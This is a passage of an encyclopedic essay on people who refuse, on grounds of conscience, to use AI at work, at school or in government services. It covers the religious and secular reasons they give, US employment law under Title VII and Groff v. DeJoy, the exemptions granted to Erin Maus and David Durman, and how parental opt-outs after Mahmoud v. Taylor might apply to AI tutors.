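# Conscientious objection to AI at work, at school and in government services

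## What it means to refuse AI on grounds of conscience

An employee who makes digital films and videos told his employer that his religion forbids him to work on projects containing AI-generated imagery. Nancy Delogu, an employment lawyer representing the employer, described the request to the trade publication HR Dive (2026) while the employer was still gathering facts.

Conscientious objection means refusing to take part in something an institution requires because doing so would violate one's religious or moral convictions. Familiar objectors include conscripts who will not fight and doctors who will not perform certain procedures. With AI, the requirement may come from an employer, a school or a government office, and people disagree about whether there should be a right to refuse it.

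Some philosophers define conscientious refusal more narrowly than others. John Rawls, whose wording appears in *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in Jon Mandle and David Reidy's reference work on his thought, defined it as "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". That definition fits a conscript who refuses call-up papers, but it fits poorly when a tax office replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, because nobody orders callers to use the chatbot and those who refuse just get no answer. Alberto Giubilini's entry on conscience in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a wider definition, which covers refusing anything a person's profession or the law would normally expect of them. The wider definition is more useful for AI, but it needs to be extended slightly to cover refusing any condition that an institution attaches to a job,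 a school place or a service.

Conscientious objection is also narrower than reluctance. Symons (2022), in *Why Conscience Matters*, ties conscience to a commitment to moral integrity, which explains why overriding it differs from overriding a preference. Someone who dislikes a chatbot expects using it to make her working day worse, while an objector believes using it would be wrong. A rough test is whether the person would still refuse if the practical problem were fixed, as an objector in the strict sense would. Someone who refuses an AI system because it makes mistakes should accept an accurate one, and someone who refuses because of what happens to their data should accept one that keeps none.

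Motives for refusing AI can be mixed. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, a column of legal advice for employers, describe an employee who first complains about the learning curve and raises a religious objection only after hearing that the tool is compulsory. They think an employer may then have grounds to ask about sincerity, but they advise treating a request that mixes religious and secular reasons as religious. They also cite Pew Research Center surveys in which Americans worried about AI's effect on creativity, relationships and jobs, and more than half wanted more control over its use in their lives. Most of that unease is not conscientious objection, though some of it could become so.

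Civil disobedience differs from conscientious objection in its aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the standard account, which comes from Rawls, defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law by people who want to change a law or policy and who accept the legal consequences. A clerk who asks her manager to let her write her own reports is a conscientious objector. If she blocks the road to a data centre to get the city to withdraw its permit, she is engaging in civil disobedience. *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (Brownlee, 2012) disputes the common liberal view that private objectors have a stronger claim than civil disobedients to a moral right or a legal defence.

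### Four kinds of contact with AI

An AI-mediated service is a service or task in which an AI system carries out, decides or shapes the dealings between a person and an institution. People encounter AI in four ways: by using it themselves, receiving a service from it, being judged by it, or working with something it produced. The examples below are invented but describe ordinary situations.

| Contact | At work | At school | In government services |
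|---|---|---|---|
| Operating an AI tool | A manager tells a marketing writer to draft copy with a chatbot | A teacher sets an exercise that pupils must do with a chatbot | An agency accepts applications only through an AI form-filling assistant |
| Receiving a service from AI | An AI agent handles all questions to the payroll office | An AI tutor replaces a weekly session with a teacher | An AI agent answers the tax helpline |
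| Facing judgement by AI | Software scores a recorded job interview | An AI system marks an essay | An AI system recommends whether to approve a benefit claim |
| Working with AI's output | An editor revises text that a colleague generated | A pupil revises from a worksheet that AI wrote | A claimant must reply to a letter that AI drafted |

Some rows overlap. Talking to an AI helpline, for example, is both receiving a service and operating a tool. But someone who objects to one row may accept the others, so an institution that grants a request needs to know which rows it covers. Solowey and colleagues tell employers to ask at the outset whether an employee wants to stop using a particular tool, such as Microsoft Copilot, or wants to avoid any work product that AI has touched. They treat AI that makes decisions about the employee as a separate problem, partly because state laws may already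 regulate it. Mollman (2026) reports in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the University of Kentucky granted a research administrator, David Durman, an exemption covering only the first row. It excused him from using AI himself but warned him that he might still have to work with colleagues who do.

Requests to avoid AI's output are the hardest to limit. Nathaniel Glasser, another employment lawyer, gave HR Dive the example of an assembly line where AI helps to make the goods, so even people doing purely manual work handle its products. An employer could hardly accommodate a worker there who wanted no contact with them. The limits of the film worker's request were also unclear. Delogu's client had to find out whether a tool that automatically enhances an image counts as AI, whether the man had already used such tools, and whether he also objected to anyone uploading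 his work to an AI platform, which the company might have been unable to prevent.

### The grounds objectors give

Lawyers who handle requests to avoid AI on grounds of conscience have given some of the most detailed accounts of why people make them. These accounts draw on the lawyers' own caseloads and reading, so they are good evidence that some people have a particular reason but don't reliably show how common it is.

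Some objectors believe that God gave human beings a particular place in creation and that AI intrudes on it. This belief draws on the passage in Genesis in which God makes human beings in his own image. Solowey and colleagues list it beside a related belief, that putting AI ahead of faith is idolatry. Rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 made a more specific argument. According to Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, they held that commentary on the Torah has divine character only if it comes from a Jew, who has a soul, and that the effort of study, which they call *ameilut* or toil, is part of what makes it holy. On that view, even a correct answer from a machine is useless to the student, because the student has skipped the toil.

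A second group of objectors thinks that people must answer for their own judgements and cannot answer for one they handed to a machine. James Paul, a lawyer at the firm Ogletree Deakins, told HR Dive that the religious objections he sees tend to concern either AI's environmental impact or this loss of human decision-making, particularly with "agentic" AI, which takes actions as well as answering questions. People can also hold this view without believing in God. A caseworker may refuse to let software make her decisions, and a claimant may refuse a decision for which no human will answer.

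Other grounds concern harm to third parties. Delogu mentioned people who think AI unethical because it displaces workers or because of its use in illegal acts, especially in war, and Paul mentioned the energy and infrastructure it needs. People often combine objections, and Mollman records the religious, environmental and ethical reasons of Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer. Objections based on harm are claims about complicity, meaning moral responsibility for a wrong that one assists or benefits from but does not commit. Unlike beliefs about creation, these claims depend on facts, so someone who refuses a tool because of the electricity it consumes has less reason to refuse one that uses very little. Solowey and colleagues make a similar point about the law, where there may be no real conflict to resolve if a request rests on a mistake about how the employer uses AI.

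The last ground is fear of the "mark of the beast", a symbol from the Book of Revelation. Believers connect it with the followers of the Antichrist, according to lawyers at Ogletree Deakins (*The Mark of the Bot*, The National Law Review, 2026). A West Virginia coal miner refused a biometric hand scanner for this reason and won damages in *EEOC v. Consol Energy*. Solowey and colleagues note that people have since cited the mark in objecting to vaccines, and they expect some employees to cite it against AI.

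A person's reason for objecting largely determines how many of the uses in the table above they need to avoid. Fear of the mark applies most naturally to systems that identify or register people, and gives no obvious reason to avoid a memo that AI drafted. The Lakewood rabbis' argument about toil applies to students who use AI to do their thinking, but has little bearing on someone waiting for a decision on a benefit claim. Objections about jobs, energy or war could in principle apply to every row, because any use of AI may add to the demand for it, but the pupil with the worksheet adds almost nothing. One of the main disputes is over how small a contribution must be before a person is no longer complicit.

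### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The best-known religious statement on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) by Pope Leo XIV. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican published it on 25 May (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

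Leo bases his warning on the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which people with a single language try to build a tower to heaven until God confuses their speech and scatters them. He describes a "Babel syndrome", meaning an "idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak" and the pretence that one digital language can turn everything, even "the mystery of the person", into data and performance. He writes that "new forms of dehumanization" threaten human dignity. In Mollman's summary, Leo believes AI should remain subordinate to human judgement, conscience and responsibility.

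Leo has not told people to reject AI. He objects to uses of it that place profit above people or reduce persons to measurements, and his demand that human judgement stay in charge of AI makes sense only if people go on using it. He has also acknowledged its potential benefits. Solowey and colleagues accordingly say that one can read the letter as a moral framework for using AI. Michael Naughton, who directs the Center for Catholic Studies at the University of St. Thomas, said that someone who takes the pope's remarks to mean "I don't have to use it" at work is "probably going down the wrong alley"; the question Leo raises is whether AI enlarges or diminishes human agency.

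Catholics can therefore cite Leo in support of a refusal but cannot say that he commanded it. His words probably help people whom AI judges much more than someone who would rather not draft emails with a chatbot. A system that scores job applicants, for example, comes close to translating a person into data and performance. The pope's view is not decisive under US law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the ban on religious discrimination at work, accepts that members of one religion can hold different protected beliefs.

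### Communities that restrict AI

Other large religious bodies have mostly taken a similar position. The National Law Review's list of religious statements and guidance on AI includes some from Latter-day Saint, evangelical, Lutheran, Presbyterian, Seventh-day Adventist, Islamic, Jewish and Hindu organisations, and most discuss how to use AI ethically and limit its harms. The lawyers HR Dive interviewed could not name any mainstream religious text or organisation that prohibits AI altogether.

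Some Haredi Jews, who follow a strict interpretation of Jewish law, have gone much further. In February 2026, senior rabbis of Gur, a Hasidic dynasty with followers in Israel, Britain and the United States, published a letter calling AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The rabbis forbid all dialogue with AI by telephone, computer or any other means, even to earn a living, and expressly include AI customer service, according to a fuller report by Israel National News. They say they worry that people have come to treat AI as a friend who is always available and have become addicted to its company. With approval and supervision, followers may use certain tools that only produce an output, such as image generators.

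The Gur rule is almost the opposite of the film worker's. With permission, a Gur Hasid could generate the images that the film worker's religion forbids him to touch, but could not call an AI helpline that the film worker might use without hesitation. If a government office moved its telephone service to AI, anyone who keeps the Gur rule would be unable to use it.

Even among Haredim, such rules vary and remain unsettled. Rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement had issued an earlier ban that singled out OpenAI (JTA). In May 2026 the Satmar leader Aaron Teitelbaum told his followers to avoid any device that gives access to AI, including phones with rabbinic approval (Israel National News), but he leads only one of the two Satmar branches (Tikvah, 2026). Haredi Judaism has no central authority, and *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood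 rabbis' attempt at a ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes AI use spreading through ultra-Orthodox Israel despite the warnings. Keene thinks a total ban is no more likely than the internet ban that rabbis sought in 2012 before settling for filters. An official who wants to know whether someone's religion forbids AI will often be unable to tell from the religion alone, and will have to ask what the person believes.

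### Four answers

Views on whether such objectors should have a right to refuse fall into roughly four camps. Some people would exempt workers or pupils with a sincere religious or moral conviction from a rule that still binds everyone else. Others would let anyone get the same service or decision from a person, without having to give a reason. A third camp would hold everyone to the same requirements, on the ground that private conviction should not decide who has to follow them. The fourth would have the public or its representatives decide whether an institution uses AI at all. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that officials in both cities did this in September 2026, when they imposed moratoria on students' use of AI.

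## Exempting workers who object

When an employer makes AI part of the job, a worker who thinks using it is wrong must act against her convictions or risk losing income she probably needs. People in the first camp think she should not have to choose. They would exempt her whenever the employer can reasonably manage it, and they argue that American law already requires this. In *Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds Employee's Right to Religious Accommodation*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Perry (2023) wrote that employees "must not be forced to choose between their faith and their job".

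Perry was writing about a man who refused to work on Sundays, but people with very different politics now apply the principle to AI. Mehta (2026), in *Atheist wins "religious exemption" to get out of using AI at work*, welcomed one such exemption as a way to keep employers from forcing AI on people. Fish Stark of the American Humanist Association, which represents nontheists, commented below the article that humanists would use their religious liberty "to reject corporate greed and forced automation".

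An exemption requires less of an employer than a ban on AI would, because the employer and the rest of the staff can keep using AI. Nobody has to agree that the objector is right. David Durman, the Kentucky administrator whose exemption Mehta welcomed, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, that he was "not trying to affect other people's work".

### The steps under Title VII

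Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits religious discrimination by employers with 15 or more employees. A 1972 amendment defined religion to include practice as well as belief, and employers must accommodate an employee's religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". The act does not mention AI, but the duty applies to job requirements in general, so lawyers reason by analogy from older disputes, such as those over work on the Sabbath.

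Suppose a manager tells the marketing writer from the table above to draft copy with a chatbot, but she believes that God gave her the work of writing and that handing it to a machine is idolatry. To claim an accommodation, she needs a belief that is religious and sincere. The belief can qualify even if it is unconventional and no denomination teaches it, according to *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* (2026), from the employment law firm FordHarrison. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that even a belief held by only one person can qualify. Solowey and colleagues explain that the EEOC tells employers to assume that an employee is sincere unless they have objective evidence that she is not.

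The belief must also conflict with something the job requires. The conflict is clear if a manager requires the writer to use the chatbot, but it may not be if the manager only recommends it. FordHarrison considers it unclear how courts would treat jobs in which the employer encourages AI without requiring it, which probably describes many office jobs.

The writer then has to tell her employer about the conflict. The EEOC encourages them to talk promptly, so that the employer learns which tool and which tasks she objects to and whether a narrow change would be enough. She might accept a spelling checker and object only to generated text. FordHarrison suggests that an employer could let the objector do the work by hand, give her a tool without AI, pass a few AI-dependent tasks to colleagues, reduce her role in reviewing AI output, or grant a temporary exception while managers look for a permanent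 solution. She cannot insist on the arrangement she prefers, because the Supreme Court held in *Ansonia Board of Education v. Philbrook* (1986) that an employer meets its duty by offering any reasonable accommodation.

An employer that offers the writer no accommodation must prove that accommodating her would cause undue hardship. If she thinks the refusal is unlawful, she can file a charge with the EEOC and later sue.

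### How much hardship an employer must show

Until 2023, employers often won at this last step. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), a case about an employee who kept a Saturday sabbath, the Supreme Court wrote that an employer need not bear more than a "de minimis", or trifling, cost. Many lower courts treated that phrase as the whole test. Under that test, the marketing writer's employer could have refused her request by showing that she would take slightly longer to write each advertisement.

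The Court abandoned that reading in a case brought by Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who worked for the US Postal Service and would not work on Sundays. Andrew Strom, a union lawyer writing on the labour-law site OnLabor, notes that Groff's job involved no Sunday work until the Postal Service made an agreement with Amazon and started to require it. Many people who object to AI are in a similar position, because the duty they object to did not exist when they took the job.

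In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer who denies an accommodation must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". A trivial burden no longer justifies a refusal (Howe, 2023, *Justices rule in favor of evangelical Christian postal worker*). Courts must consider the particular accommodation and its practical effect, given the nature, size and operating costs of the business. A company with two hundred copywriters may therefore have to grant a request that an agency with three could refuse.

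The decision also restricts what an employer can count as a burden. Extra work or resentment among colleagues matters only if it affects the business itself, for instance by slowing service or making it less safe. An employer who rejects one arrangement must also consider others. Roll Call's *Supreme Court broadens religious protections for workers* (2023) quotes the Court's example of an employer who decides that making other staff work overtime would be too burdensome. So the marketing writer's manager could not refuse merely because nobody wants to take over her chatbot tasks. He would have to consider whether she could write the copy herself.

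*Groff* clearly raised the employer's burden, but the justices did not say how large a cost is "substantial", and they sent Groff's case back to the lower courts without deciding whether he should win. Strom suspects that they reached unanimity by leaving these questions open. Nearly three years later, Bloomberg Government reported that federal appeals courts were still working out what the new test requires.

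A refusal to use AI could still cause undue hardship in many jobs. FordHarrison's examples include a role in which AI use is essential, a client contract that requires it, a core business system with AI built in, and productivity or response-time standards that a person cannot meet without AI. The firm advises employers to collect concrete evidence, such as lost output or the cost of extra staff, because a court is unlikely to accept a general statement that AI is "efficient". The amount of output lost when a worker objects varies a great deal between jobs.

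The answer also changes over time, which is a weakness in the first camp's position. Michael Steinberg, a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, told Bloomberg Government that an accommodation that is reasonable today may not be reasonable for the same employer in a year. Suppose the marketing writer's colleagues all begin to produce three times as much copy with AI, and clients start to expect correspondingly lower prices. Her exemption could then become a substantial cost, although neither her work nor her belief has changed. Title VII therefore protects objectors less as their workplaces come to depend on AI, which is also when they need more protection.

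Supporters could reply that the rule was always a compromise between an employee's conscience and an employer's business. An exemption that lasts three years still gives an objector three years of work and time to look for another job. That is reasonable, but supporters who argue this way concede that the exemption may only postpone the point at which objectors must choose between their job and their conscience.

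### Religion in the EEOC's 2026 enforcement plan

On 4 June 2026, the EEOC replaced the enforcement plan it had adopted under President Biden. The new *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed by the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, runs to fiscal year 2029. It lists four of the chair's priorities. One is to protect workers' "religious liberty rights to receive religious accommodations" and to be free from religious discrimination, harassment and related retaliation. The other three concern diversity programmes, discrimination against American workers, and single-sex spaces. According to HR Dive, the agency had already been pursuing similar priorities for more than a year.

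The EEOC's plan sets out where the agency will investigate and sue but places no new obligations on employers, according to Venable's *The EEOC's New Enforcement Plan Puts Employers on Notice* (2026). It does make a lawsuit over AI somewhat more likely. A summary in the National Law Review explains that the EEOC wants to bring cases that build on recent Supreme Court decisions, including those on religious accommodation. An employer who dismissed a devout worker for refusing to use a chatbot, with little evidence of what an exemption would cost, would give the agency such a case.

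Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* reports that Rex Healthcare agreed to pay $150,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit, which accused the company of unlawfully refusing a remote employee a religious exemption from its Covid-19 vaccine rule. According to MRA's *AI and Religious Accommodation*, employees filed 3,710 charges of religious discrimination in 2025, only 4.2% of all charges to the EEOC, and that number covers every kind of religious complaint.

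### Erin Maus

Erin Maus, 34, writes software for a large tech-entertainment company in North Carolina. Futurism describes her religion, Unitarian Universalism, as pluralistic and rooted in the inherent worth of every person. In April 2026 she asked her employer to excuse her from using AI on religious, environmental and ethical grounds. The employer agreed in mid-May, before Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*.

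ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Employees' religious objection to using AI for work* (2026) quotes a report that Maus received permission "to avoid using workplace AI on religious grounds". She told Business Insider that she now writes and reviews her code by hand, which "seems crazy to say" because everyone did so two years earlier.

The A.V. Club's *Woman successfully nabs religious exemption from using AI at work* points out that the worker won her exemption on her own beliefs alone, as Title VII is supposed to allow. Her denomination had not taken a position on AI when she applied.

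Maus has one of the jobs in which lawyers expected exemptions to be difficult. A month before her approval, Whittney Barth, who directs the Emory University Center for the Study of Law and Religion, told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only tangentially. Maus's employer may have agreed because it judged the burden small, or just because it wanted to keep a good engineer. Its agreement is evidence that an exemption can work in software development, but not that a court would require one if a company refused.

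### David Durman

Durman, 45, edits grant applications and handles compliance for the University of Kentucky. He read David Hume and the Stoics as a teenager and has been a humanist for about 30 years. He describes humanism as a nontheist system centred on human well-being and responsibility for one's own choices. He already switches off AI features wherever he can, including the AI answers in Google searches.

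The university was encouraging staff to use AI in their jobs but had not told Durman to. By June, its training hub had connected more than 2,000 employees with courses and other ways to learn about AI. Durman told Osmonbekov that colleagues and managers made "mounting suggestions" about the tools, and he wanted an exemption before any suggestion became a requirement. Maus's case gave him the idea. He asked the American Humanist Association for help, and its lawyer Alexandria Huiskens worked on the request with him.

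According to the association's own announcement, *Humanist Secures Workplace Accommodations from Personal AI Use* (Beyer, 2026), he applied to the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in late August. Durman and Huiskens met officials in mid-September to discuss, among other things, whether his views were sincere. The office approved the request on 25 September after finding that it would place no undue burden on his department. Durman called the process "very straightforward".

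The approval excuses Durman only from personally using AI to complete his work. He may still have to work with colleagues who use it, attend meetings that involve it and submit material through websites that use it. He must still perform the essential functions of his job, which the university found he could do without AI. The approval covers nobody else at the university, and it may not be permanent. Jay Blanton, a university spokesperson, said the university may review accommodations as technology and people's duties change.

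Durman objects mainly to generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He told *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that he does not mind autocorrect in the same way, because generative AI can involve "the offloading of cognitive ability" and of decisions. In his statement for the association, he also cited lost livelihoods, environmental damage and the "theft of human creativity".

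An exemption from using AI almost completely solves the problem of AI doing a person's thinking for him. It only partly removes his complicity in environmental harm, because he will still take part in meetings and use submission systems that run on AI. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, suggests that Durman could read what an AI produces and apply his own judgement to it, and that he may be making himself less effective by ruling this out. This is a fair challenge to the argument about judgement, but it does not address the argument about harm. Under Title VII, in any case, neither Durman's employer nor a court should decide whether his reasoning is correct.

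A court might have found Durman's request premature. None of his duties conflicted with his belief, and without such a conflict Title VII probably did not require the university to do anything. Applying early still helped him, because the university could agree while giving up almost nothing, and he put his belief on record before anyone could suspect him of inventing it to escape an unwelcome order.

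### What the two cases leave undecided

Both employers agreed to the requests, so no judge has considered whether they had to. Nugent describes the stories as "bosses and staff agree on how to do jobs". Corporate Compliance Insights notes that Maus's employer acted voluntarily, before anyone made a legal claim, and that her case sets no binding precedent. As of June 2026, FordHarrison had found no appellate decision on a religious request to avoid workplace AI. News coverage up to the end of November also appears to include no report of a lawsuit, dismissal or refused request of this kind.

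The two cases show that some employers regard an exemption as workable, but not that employers always agree to one. A worker whose employer refuses may stay quiet to protect her job or because she is negotiating through a lawyer, while an advocacy group has good reason to announce a success. Litigation is also slow, and most of the public interest in these requests dates from May 2026 or later. The cases provide little evidence about what happens to an objector whose employer has built the job around AI.

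### Whether the pope's letter gives Catholics a ground

Many commentators expected *Magnifica Humanitas* to lead to a wave of requests. Jonathan Segal, an employment lawyer at Duane Morris, called it "inevitable" that some employees would rely on it, because the pope raises human dignity as a theological matter. Workers could point to Leo's remark that "a slower pace in adopting AI does not mean opposing progress", but that remark concerns how quickly society adopts AI and does not tell any individual to abstain.

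The text therefore supports Michael Naughton, the Catholic scholar who thinks people who read Leo this way are probably mistaken. But the legal issue is what the worker herself believes. A Catholic who told her employer that the pope forbids chatbots would be wrong. If she said instead that reading Leo had convinced her she would sin by letting a machine write in her name, Naughton's reading would not defeat her claim.

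So far, the letter has mattered less than the commentary suggested. Maus received her exemption before Leo published the letter. Durman told Osmonbekov that he had read parts of it but it did not necessarily influence his request.

### Whether the rule favours religion

Suppose two engineers refuse to use AI because of the electricity that data centres consume. One regards care for the earth as a religious duty, and the other came to the same view through years of environmental politics. Title VII may protect the first but not the second, because the EEOC does not count social, political or economic philosophies, or personal preferences, as religious beliefs. Critics question this distinction because both engineers would feel equally guilty about using the tool and could lose their jobs for refusing.

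Defenders of the rule can answer that religion does not require a god in this area of law. The EEOC's regulations cover moral or ethical beliefs "sincerely held with the strength of traditional religious views". The agency took that standard from *United States v. Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh v. United States* (1970), in which the Supreme Court allowed men without conventional religious beliefs to claim exemption from military service as conscientious objectors. Durman is an atheist, and he used the same procedure as a believer would. He and Maus both cited the environment, a secular reason, and still obtained exemptions.

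This answer only partly closes the gap. Durman could point to three decades of following a recognised philosophy and to an organisation whose published manifesto his lawyer cited in the request. The second engineer may care just as much but have no comparable evidence. The rule probably also favours people who know how to describe their convictions in religious terms, or who have a lawyer to do it for them. Nugent notes that international human rights law protects freedom of "religion or belief", which expressly includes nonreligious beliefs, but even a broader definition has to exclude mere opinion.

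Someone who finds the distinction unfair could argue for a wider exemption. In *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace*, Barth considers whether a conscience law like those that protect health workers who object to abortion could fill gaps in existing law. Such a law could protect people who refuse to perform a specified act, such as using generative AI, whatever the source of their objection. It would also cover many more objectors, which would increase the burden on employers and colleagues.

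Widening the definition would not settle disputes between equally sincere people. Nugent imagines two humanists on the same team, one who thinks using AI is immoral because it undermines human autonomy, and one who thinks it is immoral *not* to use AI where it makes people more productive. An employer could apply the same legal test to both and reach different results, because their requests would affect the business differently.

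Workers whose objections are purely political have some protection under labour law. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace*, another law firm's advice to employers, notes that the National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who join together to raise concerns about AI, and that some union contracts require employers to bargain over its introduction. These protections do not depend on workers' beliefs, but they cover organising and speaking up, and do not excuse individual workers from using the tool during bargaining.

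## Excusing pupils and students who object

Erin Maus and David Durman asked for exemptions for themselves. In schools, the objector is often a parent, but the child is the one who would use the AI and may have a different opinion or none. Title VII covers employees, so it does not help these families. Parents have to rely on the Constitution, state law or whatever their school district is willing to allow.

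The case for excusing a child is stronger than the case for excusing a worker in one respect. A worker can look for another job, but the law requires children to attend school, and many parents cannot afford a private one. The case is weaker in another respect, because a parent's conviction may harm the child. A father who keeps his fourteen-year-old daughter away from AI, for example, may leave her without a skill she will need.

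### From the Amish to the storybooks

The leading American precedent is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish parents refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, because high school would expose the children to "worldly" influences and take them away from the community during the years when they had to learn its work. The Supreme Court held that the law violated the parents' right to the free exercise of religion. It added that few other religious groups could make such a convincing case.

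In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Yoder* to individual lessons. In the 2022–23 school year, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to English lessons, including five books for children aged about 5 to 11. At first, schools told parents when teachers would read the books and excused children whose parents objected. Tamer Mahmoud and Enas Barakat, who are Muslim, asked that their son be excused from a reading of *Prince & Knight*, and the principal let him sit outside the classroom. In March 2023 the board announced that it would end the notices and the opt-outs. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, lost in two lower courts, and won 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

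Under *Mahmoud*, parents must first show that a school requirement "substantially interferes" with their child's religious development, or poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Judges consider the family's beliefs, the school's requirement, the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures children to conform. If the parents succeed, the school must show that its policy serves an interest "of the highest order" and is narrowly tailored to that interest. This is much harder than showing undue hardship, so a parent who passes the first stage has better protection than Maus or Durman would have had in court.

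The Court ordered the board to tell the parents before a teacher used one of the books, or a similar one, and to let their children miss the lesson. The parents gained no control over what other children read. The order was provisional, but a federal judge made the arrangement permanent in a consent judgment in February 2026, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The district must now email parents descriptions of the relevant texts before each marking period.

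### The burden on schools

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting for three justices, predicted "impossible administrative burdens". Schools would have to guess which lessons might offend members of more than 370 religious groups. Teachers would have to rewrite homework and exams for individual children, and someone would have to supervise those who left the room. She pointed out that most states with opt-outs limit them to a particular course or unit, which a school can manage centrally. She thought poorer districts would avoid the trouble by removing any material that might provoke an objection.

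Justice Samuel Alito replied for the majority that several states already allow broad opt-outs without widespread problems. Montgomery County let parents withdraw children from sex education. A quarter of its elementary pupils were learning English, and it ran separate lessons for many of them. If opt-outs from the storybooks were harder to manage, he argued, the board had caused the difficulty by including the books in ordinary English lessons.

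The board said that principals and teachers "could not accommodate the growing number of opt out requests" without disrupting classes. It also worried that children would feel stigmatised if classmates left the room when a teacher read a book about families like theirs. Its lawyers later referred to "unsustainably high numbers of absent students", but neither the majority nor the dissent gives a figure. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Edward Ahmed Mitchell of the Muslim advocacy group CAIR had complained that the district could supply "not a single number".

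K-12 Dive found that, after the ruling, 43 families had asked to opt out by 18 September 2025. Christopher Thomas, who teaches education policy at the University of Florida, writes in Lapis (2026) that these families had about 60 of the district's nearly 160,000 pupils, or roughly one in 2,700. The Banner reported that the number of families had risen to 56 by the end of the first semester.

These numbers are evidence against the prediction of chaos, but the board may still have had a real problem. Many of the earlier requests were not religious, according to the dissent, and more than 1,000 parents signed a petition to restore the opt-outs. Some of the strongest objectors had moved their children to private schools by the time the Court ruled. Requests can also cluster, so one teacher may have six children to send elsewhere even in a district with very few requests overall.

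Sotomayor's argument is stronger when the objection is to AI. A teacher reads a storybook in one lesson and can tell parents the date, but a district that builds an AI tutor into mathematics, reading and homework would have to provide an alternative for an objecting child every day. A judge could still give Alito's reply that a board cannot avoid its duty by "deliberately designing its curriculum to make parental opt outs more cumbersome", since the district chose to use AI that way. But the district might have spread the tutor across subjects to help children learn, without considering objectors. The case could depend on how much weight the judge gave to that motive.

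### Whether the ruling reaches an AI tutor

Suppose an elementary school replaces a weekly teacher-led session with one in which an AI tutor teaches fractions, and a mother objects on religious grounds. She objects to how the school teaches, whereas the Montgomery County parents objected to what the books taught.

She would lose on a narrow reading of *Mahmoud*. Alito called the storybooks "unmistakably normative" and relied on guidance that encouraged teachers to correct children who disagreed with them. Thomas, the Florida scholar, infers that an opt-out claim probably needs a value judgment in the material and some pressure on pupils to accept it. A lesson on adding a half to a quarter involves neither.

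But the majority did not limit its test to content. It told courts to look at the "educational requirement or curricular feature at issue", which could easily include a tutor. The parents in *Yoder* likewise objected to what years in a high school would do to their children, not to a particular book or message. Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate opinion. Responding to Sotomayor's warning that his reasoning could prevent schools from teaching modern subjects such as computer literacy, he wrote that a compulsory curriculum about "contemporary worldly society" may violate the Constitution however useful it is. No other justice joined that opinion, so it is weak authority, but it is the closest any of them came to the mother's case.

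A parent's chances of having her child excused from using an AI tutor probably depend on why she objects. If she shares the Lakewood rabbis' belief that the toil of study is holy, she can argue that a machine which supplies answers teaches her child to abandon a religious practice. A parent who follows the Gur rabbis could say that the tutor offers the companionship they warn against. Both arguments concern the child's religious development, which *Mahmoud* protects. A mother who objects to the electricity the tutor consumes has a much weaker claim, even if she regards care for the earth as a religious duty. Using the tutor may make her family complicit in a harm, but it does not obviously turn her child away from the faith.

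An AI tutor can also raise the problem of content. A child learning fractions may ask the chatbot whether two men can marry or whether God exists, and it may well answer. Young children often trust their teachers, as the majority emphasised, and some may trust an AI tutor in the same way. The Court's remedy depends on a school knowing beforehand what a child will read. A school cannot warn parents about a reply that a model has not yet generated, so it would have to block such subjects or excuse the child from using the tutor.

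*Mahmoud* almost certainly does not cover some uses of AI in schools. In *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), a father believed that the government's use of a Social Security number for his daughter would harm her spirit. The Court rejected his claim because the Constitution does not let citizens dictate how the government runs its internal affairs, such as its choice of filing cabinets. In *Mahmoud*, Alito distinguished schools on the ground that they deal directly and coercively with children. Timetabling software therefore looks like an internal matter, but an AI tutor that talks to a child does not. AI that marks essays is harder to classify, because the child never interacts with it but is affected by the marks it gives.

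Even a parent who won might gain little. As Thomas notes in Lapis, the Court did not decide whether children who opt out are entitled to an alternative lesson. Mahmoud's son missed one story while he sat outside the classroom, but a child excused from an AI tutor without a replacement would miss all the lessons it teaches.

### Lev v. Lower Merion School District

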